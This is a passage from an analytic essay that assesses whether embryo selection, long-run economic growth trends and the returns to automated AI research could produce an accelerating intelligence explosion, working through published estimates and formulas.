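Chalmers gave ordinary reproduction as an example of a method that produces intelligence but offers no obvious way to increase it. Embryo selection is meant to provide one. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

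Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, derived an approximate formula for the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo:

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), r is the correlation between the score and the trait, n is the number of embryos, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score explains a share r² of the variation in the trait between people.

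The logarithm and the square root make the gain rise very slowly with n. An eleventh embryo has a one-in-eleven chance of scoring higher than all of the first ten. After a hundred embryos, the next one has a chance of less than 1 per cent, and if it does score higher, the margin will usually be smaller. By the formula, a thousand embryos give only about 1.7 times the gain of ten.

The gain is also proportional to r, so a more accurate score helps more than extra embryos do. But r is the square root of the share of variation that the score explains, so researchers have to quadruple that share to double the gain.

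The next table shows both effects. The second column gives the average lead of the best embryo, measured in standard deviations of the score among embryos from the same parents. The last two columns convert that lead into IQ points for a score that explains 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, and for one that explains 50 per cent. (These are exact averages for a normal distribution, so they differ slightly from the formula, which is a little high for ten embryos and a little low for a thousand.)

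| Embryos | Lead of the best one | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if the score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 24.3 |

The two columns of gains closely match two published projections. The higher one comes from *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their calculation, which uses a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among the embryos and gives an average gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten. In Karavani's model, a score must explain half of all variation in IQ to produce that standard deviation.

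Karavani and colleagues simulated embryo selection using an existing genetic score, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random and simulated the embryos that each pair would produce. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raised predicted IQ by about 3 points on average. Choosing from five, a typical number for one round of IVF, raised it by about 2.5.

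The two projections therefore agree about the mathematics. They differ because Shulman and Bostrom assumed a very good score, while Karavani's group used the scores available in 2019. Even with their larger figure, Shulman and Bostrom expected simple embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years.

Individual results would also vary widely around the average gain. Karavani's group considered a much better score, explaining 15 per cent of the variation, and assumed that the score and the parents' own IQs together captured everything that genes contribute. A child chosen from ten embryos of average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. The group also examined 28 large families with adult children and found that in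 most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

### How good could the scores become?

Shai Carmi, one of the scientists behind the 2019 estimate, thought larger gains might be possible "in 20 years or so", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. The independent writer Gwern Branwen tries to work out the limit in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimating that common genetic variants can explain at least a third of the variation in measured intelligence, which would allow a gain of about 9 points from selecting among ten embryos.

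Comparing siblings gives a lower maximum. A score's accuracy in the general population partly reflects differences between families, such as wealth, which don't help to choose between embryos with the same parents. The sceptical analysis *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large sibling study to put the maximum for IQ at 14 per cent, while the score available at the time reached 4.9 per cent. In Karavani's model, 14 per cent gives a gain of about 6 points for the best of ten embryos.

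The forum post *How to Make Superbabies*, from early 2025, also gives about 6 points for ten embryos, rising to 10.5 for a hundred and 11.5 for two hundred. Its optimistic case for ten embryos is close to the sceptic's upper limit. The post concludes that choosing from more embryos will not alone produce dramatically more intelligent children.

Losses during IVF also reduce the gain. The top embryo may not survive freezing, the second may fail to implant, and a pregnancy may end in miscarriage. When Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

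Recent reviews report that companies sell polygenic embryo screening, although doctors have not yet accepted it. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, classes it as experimental, with most of the data coming from models instead of children. A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, reports that it is not part of standard care and that professional societies have warned against using it yet. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that scores work best in populations similar to those that supplied the data. A gain calculated for one population may therefore be smaller in another.

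Gene editing would avoid the need for many embryos because a laboratory would change the DNA directly. But each variant has a tiny effect, so an editor would have to change a great many of them without damaging anything else. The editor would also need to know which variants cause the difference, whereas a polygenic score can predict well using variants that are merely near the causal ones. Branwen's review of the methods, written mainly in 2016 and 2017, found that editing could not yet make more than a few changes per embryo. Writing a whole genome from scratch would remove that limit, and he estimated that it would cost about a billion dollars.

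### How many rounds fit into fifty years?

The human generation interval is the average age of parents when their children are born. Wang and colleagues estimated in 2023, from mutations in present-day genomes, that it has averaged about 27 years over the past 250,000 years. It is now longer in many rich countries. Researchers also need training, and they commonly finish a doctorate and begin independent work at about 29 or 30.

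Suppose a large group of parents chose embryos today, and their children did the same at the age of 27.

| Years from now | First selected generation | Second selected generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | born | – |
| 28 | aged 27, having children | born |
| 30 | aged 29, starting research careers | aged 2 |
| 50 | aged 49 | aged 22, at university |
| 57 | aged 56 | aged 29, starting research careers |

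After thirty years, the first generation is only starting work. After fifty, it has spent about twenty years in research, and the second generation has not started work. If each round of selection adds 3 points, the second generation would score about 6 points higher than it otherwise would have.

The loop in Good's argument is slower still, because the enhanced researchers must invent a better method of enhancement before the next round starts. If they need five years to find the method and bring it into clinics, one round takes about 35 years, so none would finish within thirty years and only one within fifty. Gifted children might start research at 20 and succeed within a year, which would cut a round to about 22 years. That would allow one complete round in thirty years and two in fifty. A software loop could complete many more rounds in the same time, so small gains per round would limit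 it much less.

### Breeding generations in a laboratory

There is one proposal for avoiding most of the wait. *Iterated embryo selection* is a technique for running many generations of selection on cells in a laboratory, so that only the last generation has to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom describe it in four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
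2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Ten six-month rounds of selection would take five years, whereas ten human generations take 270. If each round added 3 points, roughly the gain from selecting among ten embryos with the 2019 score, the total would be 30 points. If each added 11.5, it would be 115. Both totals are probably too high, because selection uses up the genetic variation among the original donors. The scores might also stop predicting accurately for people whose combinations of genes lie far outside the data. Even a total of 30 points, or two standard deviations, would be much more than a single round can achieve.

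MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that iterated selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from copying a human brain into a computer, with effects large enough to change the course of AI development this century. The case for it depends heavily on the second step, making eggs from stem cells. Scientists have done this in mice, but doing it reliably with human cells is the main obstacle.

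Branwen thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and might not be feasible for decades. The whole cycle has to work repeatedly, with errors rare enough that the final embryo is healthy. There is no steady trend in cost or performance to predict a date from, and success in the laboratory doesn't guarantee that anyone will use a method on people. His example is human cloning, which many people expected long ago but which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

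Parents might not want it either. Repeated crossing among a few embryos would cause inbreeding, so a laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful genes. With many donors, the child would be less closely related to the people raising it. Branwen roughly guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, though a laboratory could spread this over many children.

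Suppose the method became reliable ten years from now. After five years of laboratory selection, a year for implantation and pregnancy, and 29 years of growing up, the first researchers would start work in 45 years, around 2071. Better technology, including AI, might shorten the laboratory stages but would do much less to shorten childhood. These researchers could not begin to improve the method that produced them until they had grown up.

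### Could a single generation be enough?

A defender of amplification can accept all of this arithmetic and reply that further rounds are unnecessary. Exceptional scientists contribute far more than their numbers suggest, and a small rise in the average produces a much larger proportional rise at the top. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Among children chosen from ten embryos with the 2019 score, slightly under twice as many would pass that mark. With the score that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, about five times as many would. (These figures allow for the slightly narrower spread of IQ among selected children.)

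The effect on a whole country would depend on how many parents took part. Branwen doubts that IVF could account for more than about 10 per cent of American births, and British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease. If 10 per cent of children were selected, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 8 per cent with the 2019 score and by a little over 40 per cent with the better one. The larger rise might noticeably speed up research, but the effect of the smaller one would be hard to distinguish from that of hiring a few more scientists or improving the schools. Neither would come close to producing the tenfold acceleration needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

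The reply is much stronger for iterated selection, which could produce a small group with abilities that no one has had before. If they could solve AI research problems that no one else could, a single generation might start a machine loop without needing to enhance its own successors. This can't be ruled out for the second half of the century. But human amplification would then be a way of starting the machine version of the process, and it would help only if ordinary researchers with ordinary computers had not already started it during the 45 years that the group's first members would need to reach a laboratory.

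## Does the long history of accelerating growth point to a singularity?

Each round of making cleverer researchers takes decades, but people have been speeding up their own progress in a cruder way, through population growth, for thousands of years. More people have more ideas, because everyone has some chance of inventing something. Better ideas, such as the plough, let the same land feed more people, who then have still more ideas. An idea also takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, so a larger population benefits more from each idea.

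Growth has sped up enormously under this loop, and several researchers have fitted the historical data with curves that reach infinity in or near this century. If those curves predict future growth well, a singularity might be the next stage of a very old trend, and we could expect it without knowing much about AI.

### A forecast of infinite population

The best-known of these curves comes from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. In 1960 they pointed out that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got:

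N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. The value 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumes that the date was a joke.

Because the exponent is close to 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and each doubling of the population takes about half the time remaining before the formula reaches infinity. In 2000 there were 26.87 years left, and 26.87^0.99 is about 26.0, so the formula gives 179 billion ÷ 26.0 = 6.9 billion people. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion.

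| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For over thirty years the population forecast was, if anything, too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell behind within the next few years, and by 2020 the forecast was more than three times the actual population.

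Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population, so even if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would take about four years to double. The formula required faster growth than that from about 2019. But the real population stopped following the formula long before growth reached any biological limit, because people chose to have fewer children.

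### Why the human loop stopped accelerating

Kremer built the loop into a simple economic model. He assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Malthus, that population rises until it uses up the extra food that better technology provides. Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, much as in von Foerster's formula.

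He tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. For every extra billion people, the population grew about half a percentage point faster per year, and it barely grew when there were very few people, as the model requires. Three other sets of historical estimates gave similar results.

Technology might instead have accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next one easier, and the growing population might have been only a consequence. Kremer calculated how strong that effect would have to be to explain the historical record. At that strength, a doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. He thought technology had doubled since the Second World War, but no such acceleration had occurred.

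Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans restored contact. In 1500 the Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, and then Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerang. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The technological ranking of the four inhabited regions would match their ranking by size by chance only one time in 24.

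This is a clever test, but it compares only five regions, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had horses and oxen, for example. The simplest version of Kremer's model also predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density in 1500. Still, the test is some evidence that the number of minds in contact with one another matters.

The same model explains why the acceleration ended. While technology improved slowly, population growth kept pace and most people stayed poor. When technology began to improve faster, population could no longer grow quickly enough to absorb all the gains, so income per person rose. Extra income had at first helped more children survive, but as incomes rose further, parents' time became more valuable and education mattered more, so parents had fewer children. Demographers call this move from high birth and death rates to low ones the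 demographic transition. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and now have little more than two.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. More people still led to more ideas, and more ideas to more output, but the feedback loop broke because more output no longer led to more people.

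Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth theory and the demographic transition together can explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of the past 150 years. If ideas get harder to find, a growing population can keep technology advancing at a constant rate, but further acceleration requires the population to grow faster and faster.

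### One curve or several?

Population is a poor measure of progress once people start spending their gains on comfort instead of children, so later researchers turned to world product, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) assembled estimates reaching back a million years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised the earliest figures and found that a few periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the one before, fit the estimates better than a single accelerating curve.

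| Growth mode | Time to double | Became the main mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The date for industry looks strange because farming gives way to industry very gradually in this model. Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the growth modes, and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison slightly favours the growth modes, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

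The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as they did. If the next mode brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. One way of extending the pattern put the next transition at about 2067 or 2075 based on hunting and farming, or 2120 based on brains. Another put it at 1976 or 1996, both before he published his revised version in 2000.

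The next transition is hard to predict from so few earlier ones, and in the abstract of a later version Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" such a change within a century. His preferred model also did badly in his own test. Fitted to data up to 1900, it forecast a 22-fold increase in world product during the twentieth century, but world product actually grew 37-fold. Since then, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years in 2020, the midpoint of the transition to industry, but its most recent doubling took 19.

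Roodman returned to a single curve, but allowed for luck. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), starts from a simple rule:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

In Roodman's model, the growth rate of the world economy is proportional to world product raised to the power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and modeled output reaches infinity in a finite time. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

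He then added random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later growth. These shocks make the timing vary widely. Among twenty simulated histories that started in 10,000 BC, output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one, but had not done so by AD 5000 in others. Half of all such histories would reach infinity before 1527. When the simulations start from the actual economy of 2019, the median date is 2047, and the 95 per cent range for that median is 2031 to 2063.

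That range is narrower than our real uncertainty because it assumes that the rule is right. Roodman tested this assumption by repeatedly fitting the model to earlier data and comparing its forecasts with what came next. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the forecast range or above it, while all four results since 1990 were low. Random shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in one direction. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model allows.

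*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) gives a third description of the same centuries. Philippon found that productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by roughly equal amounts each year, which is slower than exponential growth. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

These models fit much of the same historical data but imply very different futures. On Roodman's curve, the economy should already be accelerating towards 2047. AI Impacts, in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, notes that if Hanson is right, growth might continue at its present pace for longer and then jump. Philippon's model implies no explosion unless another step occurs. The historical record contains only two or three major accelerations, too few to show whether they belong to one noisy curve or are separate events.

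The greatest transformation may already be behind us. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity took place in the long nineteenth century, when industry transformed work and daily life. This was not a technological singularity in the sense used here, because it involved no minds greater than ours, but it shows that a huge acceleration can happen once and then level off.

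### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil extends the argument from economies to evolution and technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he treats them as one process, in which each stage uses the products of the last to make the next. Cells made brains possible, brains made tools possible, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he says the "returns" of such a process, including speed and cost-effectiveness, increase exponentially, and gives computer chips as an example.

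In the abstract of his essay, Kurzweil (2001) goes further and claims there is "even exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". This is the doubly exponential curve from the first section, which never reaches infinity. In his mathematics, computers that help to improve computers produce ordinary exponential growth, and the second exponential comes from people spending more and more on computing. He also considers equations that reach infinity at a definite time, but prefers the doubly exponential form because it matches past trends and because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

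The acceleration he derives is not self-sustaining, because it depends on rising spending from outside the feedback loop in which computers help design better computers. If spending stopped growing, his equations would give ordinary exponential growth again.

Kurzweil's dates for AI depend mainly on trends in computing, but his wider case relies on lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. The pattern in such a list depends heavily on which milestones the compiler includes. Roodman describes an early list by the French writer François Meyer, who in 1947 identified upswings in human development at 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are roughly 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about two-fifths of the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2200. If 550 BC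 is left out, the same calculation gives a date of about 1835.

Memory also biases lists of historical milestones towards the present. Most people could name a dozen important inventions from the past century and perhaps two or three from the entire Stone Age. A list compiled that way will show milestones becoming more frequent towards the present, whenever it is made, so a scholar in 1800 could have used the same method to conclude that history was about to reach its climax.

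Economic growth figures are harder to cherry-pick, and growth has not accelerated as Kurzweil expected. In the two decades after his essay, annual growth in US real output exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* attributes the first to a housing boom and the second to the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2024 of a "productivity puzzle". Computing has improved much faster than the economy as a whole, so rapid progress in one technology doesn't automatically spread to others.

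### How good are the ancient data?

All the long-run curves share a weakness because nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer and many others use, protested that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They had Roman and Chinese censuses for part of the classical period but relied on archaeology and anthropology for earlier times.

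Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 7 million in 4000 BC. On these figures, the growth rate rose about sevenfold after 5000 BC. If the 5000 BC figure were 6 million, the rate would only have doubled. An error of a million people is entirely possible for dates this remote, so a large part of the apparent acceleration could be due to rounding.

Estimates of ancient world product add little independent evidence. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a rough value for subsistence income. Until about 1800 most people lived only a little above that level, so estimates of world product up to then mostly track population.

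A central criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is that the ancient numbers are too unreliable to show that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy. Without them, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the few centuries around the industrial revolution, and a single event with its own causes could explain that evidence just as easily. Garfinkel also objects that Kremer's main results show little more than that population growth has increased.

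Some of this criticism goes too far. Kremer's regressions still gave a clear positive relationship when he used only data from after 200 BC. The curve reaches infinity for any B above zero, so the growth rate need not rise in strict proportion to size. Even very large errors in the data leave the broad trend intact. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by about 0.07 per cent a year from then until 1600. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems about right. Garfinkel's criticism casts much more doubt on the exact shape of the curve, which any forecast of a date depends on.

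### Could AI labour repair the broken link?

The best argument for expecting another acceleration is that AI could replace the part of the human feedback loop that broke. Richer people now choose to have fewer children, but a richer company can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher. Each copy is ready to work as soon as it starts running, while a scientist takes a quarter-century or more to raise and train. More output would again lead to more minds, and so to more ideas.

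The economics behind this reply are fairly conventional. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the most plausible growth models need an exponentially growing population just to sustain exponential growth, so people who use these models should not be surprised that the growth rate has not risen since 1880. In the same models, growth can accelerate if more output leads to more people. AI could take the place of those extra people even with a fixed stock of chips because, as Ord points out, every efficiency gain adds to the AI workforce.

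This is a much better argument than extending a curve, because it identifies the mechanism that stopped and explains what could restart it. It also changes what the historical evidence is evidence for. Kremer's work suggests that more minds produce more ideas, but his minds belonged to different people with different experiences. A million copies of one AI system might have many of the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Nor did the old loop run on research alone. Extra people also ploughed fields, built workshops and tried out inventions for themselves, whereas AI systems that can only write software would leave most of that work undone. (Whether AI could transform the wider economy depends on how much of this other work it can take over.)

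The history of growth is strong evidence against treating today's growth rate as fixed. Someone in 1700 who assumed growth would continue at the pace of the previous thousand years would have been badly wrong, and a few decades of stagnation would not have made that assumption safer. An acceleration this century would therefore have precedents, although none of them came close to fitting a hundred years of progress into ten. Past growth can't establish how well AI labour would substitute for human labour, because no earlier economy had AI labour.

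Roodman's 2047 date should carry very little weight. His estimate extrapolates from a period when economic growth led to population growth, which it no longer does. If growth instead produces more AI workers, the timing of any singularity will depend on when AI systems can do the work and how much further progress each improvement in them brings. Even with this feedback restored, progress will still slow down if research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

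## How strong must the returns to AI research be for progress to keep speeding up?

Economists use an equation to compare how fast research gets harder with how fast the research workforce grows. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies, and other researchers have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine. Most attempts to calculate whether AI research could speed itself up also start from this equation.

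### From Jones's equation to a threshold

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of a technology depends on how much research people are doing and on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

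The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a given team can achieve halves each time the technology's level doubles.

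As long as people do the research, I comes from outside the equation. If AI systems do it all on a fixed stock of chips, every gain in efficiency adds researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of I gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the growing difficulty of research divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

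When λ is 1, the ratio r is the number of times that efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the last, r is 0.5. If it takes 50 per cent more work, r is about 1.7. At the threshold, where r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and a workforce that has also doubled can do that work in the same time.

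The letter r can also stand for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1 in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The ratio λ/β and this exponent both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.417, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.08.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next round, just as an epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case.

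### Why r does not fix the date

The equation also implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, r is 1.2 and λ is 1, then β is 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.833, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.167) = 0.891 times as long as the last. The doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891) = 55 months.

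If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, β falls to 0.417. Each doubling then takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the total is 107 months. The table compares these two cases with one in which r is below the threshold.

| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
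| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 38 | 50 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 47 | 73 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 | 148 | 983 | never |

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but the date at which the model reaches infinity also depends on λ and the length of the first doubling. Halving λ while keeping r the same roughly doubles the wait. A first doubling of twelve months would double every figure in the last three columns.

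The date is also very sensitive to r near the threshold. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, the model reaches infinity after about 20 months if r is 2, but after more than 15 years if r is 1.05. An estimate of r would have to be extremely precise to produce a useful date, even if the model's other assumptions were all right.

Passing the threshold would also be hard to notice. In the slower of the two accelerating cases, the second doubling takes 5.7 months instead of 6. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range from 5 to 14 months. Nobody could find a change of a few days in data this uncertain. *Recursive Criticality* argues more generally that a system can start to amplify its own progress before any acceleration becomes visible.

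Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

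The equation treats progress as continuous, although new models arrive in separate rounds, which is one of Ord's objections to it.

### What other industries show

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If a technology grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Human researchers supply the input today, but the ratio should carry over to AI researchers if they face the same problems and work in the same way.

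The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's central estimate is about 0.32. If AI research had returns that low, each doubling would take over four times as long as the last, and automating AI research would bring at most a brief burst of progress.

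There are good reasons not to rely on this figure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined the US data in *Estimating Idea Production* and found only weak evidence that the measured research input had any effect on productivity. Research input and productivity rise together so smoothly that 67 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent observations would. Bloom's group also measured research input indirectly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

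The estimate for computer chips is very different. Semiconductor research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

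In chip research, each doubling took more work than the last, but the returns were still far above the threshold. Better chips did not supply the researchers who designed the next ones, so chip progress did not keep speeding up.

### Estimates for software

AI algorithms are software, so other kinds of software should be a better guide to r than whole economies are. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software.

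| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
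| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | grew 55% a year | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

(The chess range is a conversion from the published standard error. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a program needs in order to learn, instead of how much computing power.)

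Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic-problem solvers lies entirely above it. That estimate is weakly supported because its two-year doubling time is inferred from the usual doubling time for hardware and a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

Chess has by far the best data. The researchers converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength into equivalent savings in computing time, and used the number of tests the project ran each day as the research input. They then estimated the values of λ and β that best fit both records. Dividing the growth rates instead would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value and above the threshold rather than below it.

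For the other four fields, they had only one average rate of progress and a count of the people who published papers on the subject. They therefore began with a wide range of possible values, from about 0.03 to 37, and found that even a single trend narrowed it a lot. But the results assume that Jones's equation is correct, which one trend can't test.

Based on these figures, r for AI software may well be above 1. They don't prove this, though, and the one field with detailed data has a central estimate slightly below 1.

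### From efficient software to more researchers

Even a perfect measurement of r for training efficiency would not be enough to show whether progress would keep speeding up. The simple model also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of useful research labour, but the increase could be larger or smaller. If labour grows in proportion to A^c, where A is training efficiency, the condition for acceleration becomes c × r > 1, so c matters as much as r.

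A laboratory that finds a more efficient training method can use it to train an equally capable model that is cheaper to run, and then run more copies. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden argue that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times cheaper to run, which puts c between 0.5 and 1. With the computer vision estimate of 1.4 for r, c × r would be between 0.7 and 1.4.

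The laboratory can instead use the gain to train a more capable model. A better researcher may be worth more than two ordinary ones, so c could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest a value of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. They use 2, which doubles the vision estimate to 2.8. The choice of c can therefore move the estimate from below the threshold to well above it.

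Eth and Davidson allow for the same effect more roughly. They think capability gains might double r, and that improvements made after the main training run might double it again. These later improvements include fine-tuning and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps. Their resulting best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

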